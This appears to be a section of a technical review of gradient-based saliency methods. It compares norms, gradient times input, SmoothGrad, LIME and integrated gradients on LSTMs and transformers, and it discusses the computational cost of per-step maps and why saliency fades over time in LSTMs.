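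The signed mean did poorly everywhere, as expected given its arbitrary direction. Bastings and colleagues blame it for the 12–13% precision that Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported in a similar test on short reviews.

Differentiating the probability instead of the logit made no difference to the norms or to gradient times input. With two classes and a single logit, the two gradients differ only by the factor $p(1-p)$, so they rank the words identically. The result therefore does not reduce the concern about logits in models with many classes.

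They also tried LIME, a perturbation method that hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. With 3,000 altered copies of each text, its average precision was 0.99, 0.75 and 0.75 on BERT and 1.00, 0.78 and 0.77 on the LSTM. LIME was more consistent across models than any way of reducing the plain gradient to one score per word, but it was far slower. On BERT, it also did worse than L2 for the harder shortcuts. Integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a reference input, did worse than L2 on BERT overall.

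Bastings and colleagues recommend L2 for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT. The evidence supports that advice but not much more, because each result comes from a single training run and the planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, unlike most words that a real classifier might misuse.

### Agreement in language models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, used grammatical agreement to decide which words should matter to a language model's prediction. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular because "consultant" is singular. They call "consultant" the cue and "parents", which could mislead the model, the attractor. The cue should have the higher score if the model predicts a singular verb, and the attractor should if it wrongly predicts a plural one.

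The choice of verb also depends on meaning, so Ding and Koehn replaced each model's final layer with one trained to predict only singular or plural for verbs, and masculine or feminine for pronouns. They used both natural sentences and templates for each kind of agreement. The natural gender examples were whole passages, often several hundred words long.

Their main results use gradient times input, but an appendix repeats the test with a vector norm. They also tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. They used 30 copies, so each explanation needed 30 backward passes. The table shows how often each score passed the test; guessing would pass about half the time.

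| Model | Score | Number, natural | Number, templates | Gender, natural | Gender, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 45.2% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 40.3% |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 68.3% | 64.3% | 45.9% | 68.0% |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad times input | 78.0% | 95.0% | 79.9% | 98.4% |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad norm | 54.3% | 54.9% | 39.4% | 62.5% |
| Transformer | Gradient times input | 55.1% | 72.3% | 67.4% | 78.1% |
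| Transformer | Gradient norm | 60.4% | 67.1% | 50.7% | 48.1% |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad times input | 84.2% | 89.5% | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad norm | 59.2% | 65.4% | 52.9% | 43.7% |

For the plain gradient, Bastings and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The norm beat gradient times input on all four datasets for the LSTM but lost on three of four for the transformer, so there is no general rule that norms suit transformers and products suit LSTMs. Ding and Koehn left the norm out of their main results because it performed "much worse", but their figures show this clearly only for SmoothGrad.

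They also had a good theoretical reason to leave it out, because a norm cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. On the number templates, the LSTM's SmoothGrad norm gave the cue the higher score in only 27% of correct predictions and gave the attractor the higher score in 96% of wrong ones, so it scored the attractor higher in most cases, whatever the model had predicted. In these templates, the attractor is usually the noun closest to the verb.

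Unlike the planted tokens, the cue is only assumed to be what the model used. In one example, a smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods tested gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject. The methods may have been wrong, or the model may have reached the right answer from the wrong noun.

Ding and Koehn tested the scores without assuming a right answer by measuring their consistency. They swapped nouns while keeping the agreement the same, for example replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy", and correlated the scores before and after. On the gender templates, when the model predicted the feminine, the transformer's correlation was 0.55 for gradient times input and 0.78 for the SmoothGrad version. The LSTM's correlations were closer together, at 0.45 and 0.56.

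Ding and Koehn also trained a smaller copy of each model to imitate its outputs, then compared the two models' saliency scores. For gradient times input on the transformer, the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.29, but with SmoothGrad they were 0.57 to 0.69. A low correlation does not prove that a method is unfaithful, since a 4-layer copy may compute the same answers differently from its 16-layer original. But Ding and Koehn are right to advise researchers to test a saliency method on the exact model they want to explain.

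### Context that contradicts memory

A language model can answer a question from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) made the two sources disagree so they could tell from the answer which one the model had used. One prompt states that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the prompt.

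The framework has four scenarios: one passage that contradicts the model's memory, one irrelevant passage with a tempting wrong answer, two contradictory passages with different answers, and one passage of each kind. Sun and colleagues ran these on four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared four ways of scoring words:

- feature ablation, which replaces one token at a time with a padding token;
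- integrated gradients, with 10 steps;
- the attention weights of one influential part of the final layer, called an attention head;
- MechLight, their own method, which finds the head that most favours the chosen answer over its rival and uses that head's attention weights.

They then tried to predict which source the model had used from the five highest scores in the context. With one contradictory passage, ablation scores removed about 20% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. MechLight scores removed about 17%, and integrated gradients and attention each removed about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed about 25% and ablation about 18%, and the other two again did worse.

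Finding the answer word itself was easier. Sun and colleagues scored each method by the reciprocal of the word's rank, so 1 means first place and 0.5 means second. With one contradictory passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for ablation. Integrated gradients could therefore often rank "Ankara" highly without showing whether the model had relied on the passage. When the methods missed the answer word, they often highlighted punctuation, nearby names or the question.

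All four methods became less accurate in longer contexts. Ablation and integrated gradients were biased toward the later passage, and the attention-based methods toward the earlier one. These biases remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the two passages.

Sun and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods "provide little value for understanding context usage". This is too broad, since they tested only integrated gradients and not L1, L2 or plain gradient times input. The comparison also favored MechLight, which chose its head by comparing the two candidate answers, whereas integrated gradients explained the logit of only one. Yin and Neubig's results suggest that a gradient of the difference between the two logits would have been a fairer comparison. MechLight's choice of head also depended on which source the model had used, which is what the scores were supposed to reveal.

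*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses a different design and gives some support to the pessimism about gradients. The researchers gave language models several examples of a task, only one of which settled the rule, and tested whether attribution methods could find that example. Gradient-based methods generally had more trouble as the models grew.

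### From words to passages

To find an important example or passage, we have to combine scores again, now over words. One baseline in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adds up the L1 norms of all the tokens in a source. *GBC* (2026), which measures how one language model's output affects another's, can take either the mean or the maximum over tokens, using either L1 norms or gradient times input.

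These choices can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a 100-word passage has one decisive word that scores 0.5 and the rest score zero, while every word in a 10-word passage scores 0.06. The short passage ranks higher by the sum (0.6 to 0.5) and by the mean (0.06 to 0.005), but the long one ranks higher by the maximum (0.5 to 0.06).

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found this kind of dilution in a related problem, tracing a model's answer back to the training document it came from. The model was trained on invented facts, so the right documents were known in advance. The evidence was concentrated in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document diluted it. Keeping only the highest token scores and changing the output number together raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

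The change replaces the usual loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient is the loss gradient divided by $1-p$. The division cancels the factor of $1-p$ that made loss saliency fade as the sentiment classifiers grew more confident. Without the division, this factor varies across predictions, so when we combine gradients from many predictions, tokens that the model predicts confidently count for too little.

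## Reading every output step of an autocomplete network

When a model gives an output at every step, each output has its own saliency map. Comparing the maps can show how the model's response to earlier inputs changes over the course of a text. But each map needs its own backward pass, and even a short text produces more maps than most people will read.

### Copying a sentence word by word

Li and colleagues drew such maps in the same 2015 paper as their sentiment heatmaps. They trained an autoencoder on 4 million English sentences averaging 22.5 words. An autoencoder learns to compress a sentence into a vector and then reproduce it one word at a time, using the vector and the words it has already generated. For each output word, they computed the saliency of every input word and every earlier output word, averaged over the 1,000 dimensions of the embedding.

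When the model was about to write "hate", "movie" or "plot", input saliency was highest around the same word, although nobody had labeled which input and output words corresponded. Later in the sentence, saliency shifted from the input to the words the model had already written. When it was about to write "boring", the output words "plot" and "is" had higher saliency than "boring" in the input.

Li and colleagues conclude that the input's influence fades and that the model increasingly relies on which words tend to follow each other. This cannot be the whole explanation if the model copied the sentence correctly. "The plot is" could just as well precede "interesting", so the model must have got "boring" from the input. Low saliency may hide a large contribution here, as it did for the first clause of the "though" sentence. Their account is also inconsistent, because they list "boring" among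 the words the model did match to the input.

### Predicting a word from its first letters

*Visualizing memorization in RNNs* (Madsen, 2019) uses one saliency map per output step to compare what different recurrent networks retain. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this because a network can score well by completing nearly finished words without using any earlier words.

Madsen therefore trained networks to predict the whole current word at every character. For "grammar", the correct output is "grammar" at the space before the word and at each of its letters. At the space, the network must predict the word from the preceding text alone, but by the last letter it hardly needs any context.

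The data were sequences of up to 200 characters from text8, a standard dataset for predicting the next letter. The size of the final layer implies a vocabulary of 16,384 words, plus one symbol for padding and one for unknown words. Madsen compared an LSTM with a GRU (gated recurrent unit) and a Nested LSTM. The GRU also has gates but no separate internal memory. The Nested LSTM uses a second LSTM to update the memory of the first, which is supposed to help it retain information for longer.

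| Network | Layers of 600 units | Recurrent parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 2 | 4.3 million | 52.01% |
| LSTM | 2 | 5.8 million | 51.40% |
| Nested LSTM | 1, with two internal memories | 5.8 million | 47.10% |

To see which characters each network responded to, Madsen computed a score called connectivity, the magnitude of a gradient:

$$\text{connectivity}(t, s) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert.$$

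Here $S_s$ is the logit of the correct word at output step $s$, and $x_t$ is the character at input step $t$. In an interactive figure, readers can select any character to see the connectivity of the earlier characters in shades of green and the words each network suggests.

### "Learning", "grammar" and "schools"

Madsen discusses three words in the example text, including "learning". After its first two letters, the Nested LSTM had little connectivity to earlier words and suggested only common words beginning with "l". The LSTM and the GRU both suggested "learning", but the GRU gave it a higher probability and had stronger connectivity to the earlier word "advanced".

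"Grammar" occurs twice. The first time, with little context, no network suggested the word until it had received at least four of its letters. The second time, the GRU needed only one letter, while the other two still needed at least four. The GRU's connectivity shifted from earlier words to the letters of "grammar" as more of them became available.

With only the first letter of "schools" known, the GRU again seemed to make better use of the context. The LSTM had connectivity to words from almost the entire sentence, but its suggestions were far from correct and had little to do with those words. Madsen infers that this LSTM could remember over long distances without understanding the context.

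The "schools" inference is the weakest of the three. Connectivity here is computed for the logit of "schools", which the LSTM did not suggest, so there is no reason to expect the highlighted words to match the LSTM's suggestions. The earlier words may also have lowered that logit, or raised all the logits together. The gradient of the difference between the logits of "schools" and the LSTM's top suggestion would have been easier to interpret.

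"Grammar" is more convincing because the predictions changed between the two occurrences. Something in the intervening text helped the GRU, and connectivity suggests which words may have done so. Deleting the first "grammar" and rerunning the network would test whether that word was responsible.

Madsen also measured accuracy separately for each number of known letters. The results suggested that the GRU was better at using distant context and the LSTM at using recent letters, a difference hidden by their almost equal overall accuracy. This test needs no gradients and covers many words, so it is better evidence than the three examples. Madsen warns that the connectivity maps' patterns for one text may not hold for other datasets or training settings. Readers can easily forget this warning because Madsen concludes that the GRU is "much more capable" of long-term understanding before repeating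 that the result probably depends on the settings.

### Counting the backward passes

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Backpropagation computes this table one row at a time, with one row for each output number, according to the documentation of JAX, a Python library that computes derivatives. Maps for all 200 characters therefore take 200 backward passes.

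In a network that reads from left to right, output step $s$ can depend only on input steps 1 to $s$. The number of input-output pairs for 200 characters is therefore

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 200 = \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 20{,}100,$$

compared with 200 pairs for the last output alone.

The same sum gives the amount of work. In a recurrent network, the backward pass from output step $s$ goes through $s$ time steps, so the 200 passes go through 20,100 time steps in total, about 100 times as many as the single pass from the last output. A text of 400 characters would need 80,200 time steps, about four times as many, because the work grows roughly with the square of the length.

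All these backward passes can share one forward run. According to JAX's documentation, computing an output and its gradient takes about three times as much work as computing the output alone, so a backward step takes about as much work as two forward steps. Explaining the last output then takes as much work as 600 forward steps, and explaining all 200 outputs takes as much as 40,400, or about 67 times more. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a typical factor of two to three for a gradient, and *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) gives an upper limit of four.

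Sharing the forward run uses memory because the computer must keep the network's intermediate values until the last backward pass finishes. The passes can also run in parallel. In an example from JAX's documentation, 128 of them took 70.5 milliseconds one after another but only 3.46 milliseconds together. Running them together saves time without reducing the amount of arithmetic. That function is tiny, so a large network would probably gain less.

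These counts assume we explain only one logit per step. Explaining all 16,386 logits at all 200 steps would take about 3.3 million passes. Integrated gradients would multiply either figure by the number of points on the path.

### Shortcuts

Several methods need less computation, but each loses some of the information in the full set of maps. The table shows the computation required for 200 characters.

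| Approach | Backward passes | Time steps covered | What we lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output separately | 200 | 20,100 | Nothing |
| Sum of all outputs | 1 | 200 | Which output responded; opposite effects cancel |
| Random signs, 20 passes | 20 | 4,000 | Which output responded, the sign, and some accuracy |
| Cut link to previous state | 1 | 200 | All earlier inputs |
| 35 outputs spread over the text | 35 | About 3,500 | The other 165 outputs |
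| Window of 20 characters | 200 | 3,810 | Inputs more than 19 steps back |
| Separate blocks of 20 characters | 20 | 2,100 | Everything before the current block |

It is easy to sum the outputs by accident. The TensorFlow guide *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* explains that asking for the gradient of several outputs at once returns the gradient of their sum. In its example, the separate derivatives are 4 and −0.25, and TensorFlow returns 3.75. If an input has a derivative of +0.8 for one output and −0.8 for another, the result is 0, and the input seems irrelevant to both. Taking the absolute value of the result doesn't help, because the derivatives have already cancelled.

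Summing also favours early inputs, because the first character can affect 200 outputs and the last only one. In the recurrence from the first section, the saliencies of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ for $y_3$ were 0.5, 1 and 2. For $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$ they are 3.5, 3 and 2, which reverses the order.

Random signs prevent the systematic cancellation. A backward pass can start from any weighted sum of the outputs, so we can give each output a weight $r_s$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. If $g_s$ is the derivative of output $s$ with respect to one input number, the pass returns $z = \sum_s r_s g_s$, and

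$$z^2 = \sum_s g_s^2 + \sum_{s \neq u} r_s r_u\, g_s g_u.$$

Each product $r_s r_u$ in the second sum is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so that sum averages to zero. The average of $z^2$ over many passes therefore approaches the sum of the squared derivatives. With derivatives of +0.8 and −0.8, $z^2$ is 0 when the two random signs agree and 2.56 when they differ. The average is 1.28, which is $0.8^2 + 0.8^2$.

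With $K$ passes, the standard error can be as large as $\sqrt{2/K}$ times the true value, or 32% for 20 passes. This limit falls to 14% for 100 passes, but those take about as much computation as the 200 exact passes, because every random-sign pass goes back through the whole text. The method is therefore useful only for a rough ranking of inputs by their overall effect, and it still favours early inputs.

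Another shortcut treats the previous hidden state as a constant. TensorFlow's *Advanced automatic differentiation* describes a function that passes values forward unchanged but blocks derivatives in the backward pass. If we apply it between successive hidden states in every layer, each output has a nonzero derivative only with respect to the input at its own step. The gradient of the sum then gives all 200 same-step derivatives exactly, in one pass. But the maps would not show how the GRU responds to earlier words, which is what Madsen's comparison was meant to show.

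Without the cut, we cannot read the summed gradient this way. The same TensorFlow guide shows that when outputs are not independent, a routine meant for independent outputs still returns a table of the expected shape, but its contents have "an unclear meaning".

Explaining only selected outputs keeps each of their maps exact. A text of 200 characters might contain 35 words, and 35 passes would cover the space before each one, where the network depends most on context. Those passes would miss the shift from context to letters that Madsen observed within "grammar". It would take less computation to first run the network forward, find the characters at which a prediction changes sharply, and explain only those outputs.

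We can also stop each backward pass after 20 characters, which reduces the work by about four-fifths but still takes 200 passes. To reduce the number of passes, we can cut the hidden-state link after every 20 characters. This splits the sequence into independent blocks, so one pass can cover the first output of every block, a second pass the second output, and so on. However, the first output has no earlier characters in its block and the last has 19, so their maps are not comparable.

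*RNNbow* (Cashman, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) also limits the range it displays. It shows the gradients that a recurrent network receives in training, but only near one element of the sequence. This limit is safest when we already know that the network has a short memory, but the length of its memory is often what we want to find out.

### Computing the table by column

Forward-mode differentiation computes the Jacobian one column at a time instead. It carries the effect of a small change in one input number forward through the network, which gives the derivatives of all later outputs with respect to that number. In the recurrence, one forward pass starting from $a_1$ gives derivatives of 2, 1 and 0.5 for the three outputs.

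Forward mode needs a separate pass for each input number. The parameter counts of Madsen's networks imply that each character has an embedding of 600 numbers, so 200 characters would take 120,000 forward passes, compared with 200 backward ones. For a 200-step time series with a single variable, both modes would take 200 passes. Forward mode would then use less memory, because it doesn't store intermediate values for a backward pass.

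Forward mode can also follow a change in many input numbers at once, such as the step from one letter's embedding to another's. One pass then estimates how replacing that letter would affect every later output. For text, however, replacing the letter and running the network again gives the exact effect with no more computation. Forward mode is more useful for a continuous variable such as temperature, where a small change is meaningful.

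### Following the output without gradients

The best evidence in the "grammar" example was how many letters each network needed before suggesting the word, which we can read directly from the outputs. *Deep Motif Dashboard* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016) used the same idea on networks that predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA. It plotted the network's prediction given the first letter of the sequence, then the first two, and so on, and called the results temporal output scores.

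A network that reads in one direction produces all the scores in a single forward run, since its output at step $t$ depends only on the first $t$ inputs. The recurrent networks of Lanchantin and colleagues read in both directions, so the half that reads backward has to start again for each prefix. The amount of computation then grows with the square of the sequence length, as it does for separate saliency maps.

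Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, plotted these scores for handwritten digits, which their LSTM read pixel by pixel, and for heartbeats of 216 time steps. The LSTM confidently recognised a five after reading about half the image, but switched to the right answer for a four only at the very end. Such plots can show how much of a sequence the model needs. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby point out that the plots show when a prediction changes but not how much each time step contributed to it.

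Even the timing of a switch is ambiguous here, because training compared only the LSTM's final output with the correct label. A late switch may mean that the evidence came late, or that the network had already stored the evidence but its output did not yet reflect it. Madsen's networks learned to predict the word at every character, so their intermediate outputs are easier to trust.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared prefix scores with saliency by using each to find motifs, short DNA patterns that biologists associate with a protein. From each of 500 sequences, they took the nine-letter stretch with the highest total saliency and the one where the prefix score rose most strongly from negative to positive. They counted how many stretches from each method matched a known motif and averaged the counts over 57 proteins.

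| Network | Matches from saliency | Matches from prefix scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 138.6 of 500 | 53.5 of 500 |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 168.1 of 500 | 113.2 of 500 |

Saliency did better in both cases, which makes sense if evidence builds up gradually and the prediction changes only after the motif has ended. But the test measures agreement with what biologists know, and a network may rely on other patterns.

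Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby were less impressed with gradients. Of the three methods they used to score individual inputs, they found input derivatives the hardest to interpret on both datasets. They preferred a learned mask, a set of weights that deletes as little of the input as possible while lowering the score of the correct class. The mask also did best in their numerical comparison, but that comparison measured how far deleting the highest-scoring inputs lowered the class score, and the mask was trained to do almost exactly that.

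### A grid that is too large to read

Faster hardware can shorten the time needed to compute the 20,100 pairs, but the reader still has to interpret them, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples their number. Madsen's interactive figure makes this manageable by showing one output step at a time. The reader then has to choose which of the 200 maps to look at, and the interesting ones may not be typical.

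Averaging saliency by the distance between input and output would reduce the grid to 200 numbers, which are easier to take in. These averages would show roughly how far back a network responds, but they would blur a link like the one between the two occurrences of "grammar", because repeated words can be any distance apart.

In *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues estimate how long an LSTM language model remembers different classes of words, averaging over a whole body of text. They differentiate the hidden state instead of an output, and find the directions in the embedding space that affect it most. This measures what the network retains, which may include information it never uses for a prediction.

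The grid grows again when each time step has several variables. Ten variables over 200 steps would give 201,000 cells, unless we group the variables. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby also tried their methods on recordings of several vital signs from intensive care patients. They found the resulting plots too convoluted to interpret, even though they were explaining a single classification per patient, not one at every step.

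## Why saliency fades over time in an LSTM

Saliency maps of recurrent networks are often bright near the last time step and almost blank before it. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) traces this to how gradients pass from one hidden state to the next. In its experiments, a blank early region sometimes means that the network hardly uses its early inputs, and sometimes that it uses them in a way the gradient doesn't reflect.

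### One factor per step

Take a recurrent network that gives one output $S$ after the last step $T$. An early input $x_t$ can affect $S$ only through the hidden state $h_t$, which affects $h_{t+1}$, and so on up to $h_T$. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along this path:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}.$$

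The gradient has one factor $J_i$ for every step between the input and the output. In the recurrence from the first section, each factor was 0.5. If every factor is 0.9, about 0.5% of the gradient is left after 50 steps, because $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. With factors of 0.99, about 60% is left, and with factors of 1.1, the gradient grows 117-fold.

In a real network the hidden state is a vector, so each factor is a matrix. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) proves for this general case that if no factor can multiply a vector's length by more than $\rho$, where $\rho < 1$, each extra step multiplies the upper limit on the sensitivity by $\rho$.

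### The forget gate

An LSTM keeps its separate memory in a cell state $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content computed from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, and $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates. The output gate controls how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state.

If we ignore the effect of $h_{t-1}$ on the gates and the new content, the derivative of $c_T$ with respect to $c_t$ is the product of the forget gates in between. Each gate is below 1, so the gates have to average about 0.993 to preserve half the gradient over 100 steps.

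Ismail and colleagues also conclude that the forget gate controls the fading, but their derivation exaggerates how fast it happens. They expand $\partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ and drop every term that contains a weight matrix, which leaves a factor of $o_t(1-\tanh^2(c_t))f_t$ for each step. This factor applies the output gate and the tanh at every step, but the cell state passes through them only once on its way to the final output. With $o_t = 0.5$, $\tanh(c_t) = 0.5$ and $f_t = 0.99$, their factor is 0.37, which leaves practically nothing of the gradient after 50 steps. Along the cell state, 60% of the gradient survives those 50 steps, and the last output gate and tanh reduce that to 23%.

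In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews of the paper, one reviewer could not tell which terms vanish, or why. Ismail and colleagues replied that repeated multiplication by a weight matrix shrinks them if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. However, the LSTM gradient is multiplied at each step by the sum of the forget gate and these terms, so even small terms can matter. If the forget gate is 0.95 and the other terms add 0.04, 61% of the gradient survives 50 steps, compared with 8% for the forget gate alone.

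### Forgetting and latching

Faded saliency can be accurate. In the recurrence $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$, each step halves both an input's contribution and its gradient. After fifty steps, changing the first input from −1 to 1 changes the output by less than $10^{-14}$.

Compare this with

$$h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

where every input after the first is zero. If $x_1 = 1$, the state settles at about 0.995, and if $x_1 = -1$, it settles at about −0.995. The first input determines the output however long the sequence is. But tanh is almost flat at these values, so each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03, and three steps leave less than 0.01% of it. A flat tanh may also have hidden the first clause of the "though" sentence.

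Both recurrences have almost no early saliency, but only the second relies on its early input. We can tell them apart by masking the early inputs (replacing them with neutral values) and measuring how much accuracy falls. Masking doesn't reduce the first recurrence's accuracy, but it leaves the second's state at zero, so the output no longer distinguishes the two cases.

### A block of information at different times

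Ismail and colleagues built datasets in which they knew where the information was. Each example had 100 features over 100 time steps, filled with random noise. In a block of features and steps, they added 1 to every value for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. The block covered steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100.

They measured the overlap between a saliency map $R$ and the input $x$ by the weighted Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for a blank one:

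$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}.$$

In the table, "pooling" means the classifier used the maximum or mean of the hidden states from all steps, not just the last.

| Network | Early block: overlap, accuracy | Middle block: overlap, accuracy | Late block: overlap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000, 53.4% | 0.000, 98.6% | 0.019, 100% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000, 50.7% | 0.000, 53.2% | 0.013, 100% |
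| LSTM, maximum pooling | 0.002, 99.9% | 0.001, 100% | 0.002, 100% |
| LSTM, mean pooling | 0.007, 99.9% | 0.038, 100% | 0.033, 99.9% |

When the block came early in the sequence, the ordinary LSTM performed close to chance. It had not learned to use the block, so the saliency map correctly showed no saliency there. The vanishing gradient probably kept the model from learning, since training relies on the same product of factors as saliency does.

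Saliency itself fails on the middle block. Only that block distinguishes the classes, so an LSTM with 98.6% accuracy must have used it, yet the LSTM's saliency did not measurably overlap with the block. The pooled networks also classified the early-block data almost perfectly, but their saliency hardly overlapped with that block. Pooling gives every hidden state a direct connection to the output, so fading over time cannot be the only reason for poor maps.

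The bidirectional result is odd because the backward half processes the early block last, which should make that block easy to use. Perhaps the classifier took the output at the final time step, where the backward half has processed only one input.

### Objections to the measures

The overlap scores look low partly because $|x|$ includes the noise. If the block covered 12% of the cells, a map that reproduced the block exactly and left everything else blank would score only about 0.17.

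The scores also depend on the size of the gradients, so dividing a whole map by a thousand brings the overlap close to zero without changing the ranking. A score of 0.000 therefore does not prove that the LSTM's gradients ranked the middle block below the noise, although the one middle-block map that Ismail and colleagues print shows saliency only in the last few steps. A ranking measure, such as the precision that Bastings and colleagues used for planted words, would have tested this directly.

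A second measure compares the map with a reference that is 1 inside the block and 0 outside. The same reviewer objected that the value 1 is arbitrary, since a saliency of 3 inside the block would count as an error. Ismail and colleagues replied that normalisation keeps the distance from exceeding 1. This doesn't answer the objection, and their own results include distances up to 1.024. The reviewer also questioned using weighted Jaccard on negative values, so Ismail and colleagues took absolute values.

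### Input-cell attention

To give early inputs a shorter route to the output, Ismail and colleagues changed what the LSTM receives at each step:

1. At step $t$, collect all the inputs so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$.
2. Use a small two-layer network to give each of them a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Do this $r$ times, with a different set of weights each time.
3. Use each set of weights to compute a weighted average of the inputs.
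4. Average the $r$ results into one vector $m_t$, and feed it to the LSTM in place of $x_t$.

If $a_t$ is the average weight of input $t$ at the last step, the LSTM's last input is $m_T = \sum_t a_t x_t$. The gradient with respect to $x_t$ then includes the term

$$a_t\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial m_T},$$

which does not pass through any forget gates. With 100 equally weighted steps, $a_1$ is 0.01, whereas 99 factors of 0.9 would leave about 0.00003. The cost is that the number of weights grows with the square of the length. For 100 steps, each of the $r$ sets needs 5,050 weights.

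With input-cell attention, the overlap rose to 0.103, 0.124 and 0.110 on the early, middle and late blocks. Self-attention, which weights the hidden states instead, had overlaps between 0.045 and 0.048. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on all three blocks. When the block's position varied between examples, input-cell attention's maps still overlapped more with the block than self-attention's did, but its accuracy was only 77.6%, compared with 100% for self-attention.

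The reviewers doubted that this fixed the LSTM. One pointed out that the method only adds attention before the recurrent part, which still has vanishing gradients. Another asked whether attention alone would be enough, a comparison that Ismail and colleagues left for future work. The question is a good one because these tasks hardly require memory. Averaging over all 100 steps turns a 30-step block into a value of 0.3 or −0.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 from the noise, so the last step could classify the example from that average alone.

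The first reviewer suggested that attention in the last steps alone kept saliency from vanishing. Ismail and colleagues disagreed and applied attention only to the last ten steps. Saliency still vanished, though further back than before. The reviewer replied that the sudden change in inputs may have disrupted the LSTM. The result is also hard to reconcile with their own explanation, because the last step still has a direct connection to every input, which should have preserved some saliency unless the attention weights on early inputs were tiny.

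### Brain scans followed by rest

Ismail and colleagues used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project to identify which task a person was performing from activity in 360 brain regions, training on 566 people and testing on 183. When an LSTM had to distinguish gambling from comparing objects, with about 43 time steps per example, its saliency fell only on the last few steps. With input-cell attention, the saliency maps showed regions changing in importance throughout the task.

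A reviewer's complaint that the brain data added nothing to the synthetic results led to a better test. Each example had 38 steps of gambling or a memory task, followed by 10 steps of rest. Models trained on the rest period alone performed no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the LSTM's top 10% by saliency came from the rest period, which made up only 21% of the steps.

The LSTM may really have been sensitive to small changes during rest, since those inputs were the most recent. But the rest period cannot explain how it recognised the task. Removing inputs showed that the saliency map missed information the LSTM used.

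| Network tested | Source of the top 10% removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Its own saliency | 2% |
| LSTM | The input-cell model's saliency | 6% |
| Input-cell model | Its own saliency | 9.5% |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence in the paper, because they compare two rankings on the same trained LSTM. The LSTM depended more on inputs chosen with another model's gradients than on those chosen with its own. Masking whole periods, such as the first ten steps and then the next ten, would have shown more directly how much the LSTM relied on each one.

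The third row is about a different model, a newly trained network with attention. Its saliency map does not explain why a hospital's existing LSTM flagged a patient. The change of model matters less to a neuroscientist who wants to know which brain regions distinguish two tasks, as long as the new network is accurate.

Retraining has the same limitation even if the architecture doesn't change. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the block experiments with a training method designed to make gradients easier to interpret. Saliency was again concentrated on late steps in the normally trained LSTM, but with the new method it highlighted the block wherever it was. So the fading depends on what an LSTM learns as well as on its design.

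### What the cell state keeps

Verwimp and colleagues studied how saliency fades in an LSTM language model trained on Penn Treebank news articles. For each delay $\tau$, they computed the derivative of each of the 256 values in the cell state with respect to each of the 64 values in the embedding of the word $\tau$ steps earlier. They averaged the resulting matrices over the text and applied a singular value decomposition to the average. The singular values measure how strongly different directions in the embedding space affect the cell state.

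The values fell sharply over the first five words, but some effect remained after more than 20. The memory also became more selective, as the strongest direction accounted for a growing share of the total. The tables average signed values, so opposite effects in different sentences can cancel, and the averages may understate what the cell state keeps. Verwimp and colleagues report that pronouns are remembered best, but their comparison of word classes uses a delay of zero, so it measures how strongly a word enters the cell state, not how long it stays there.

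Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, ran the corresponding removal test on another LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank. They gave it only the most recent words and measured how much worse its predictions became. It needed about 150 words for its perplexity to come within 1% of its perplexity with the full text, and about 250 words on Wikipedia articles.

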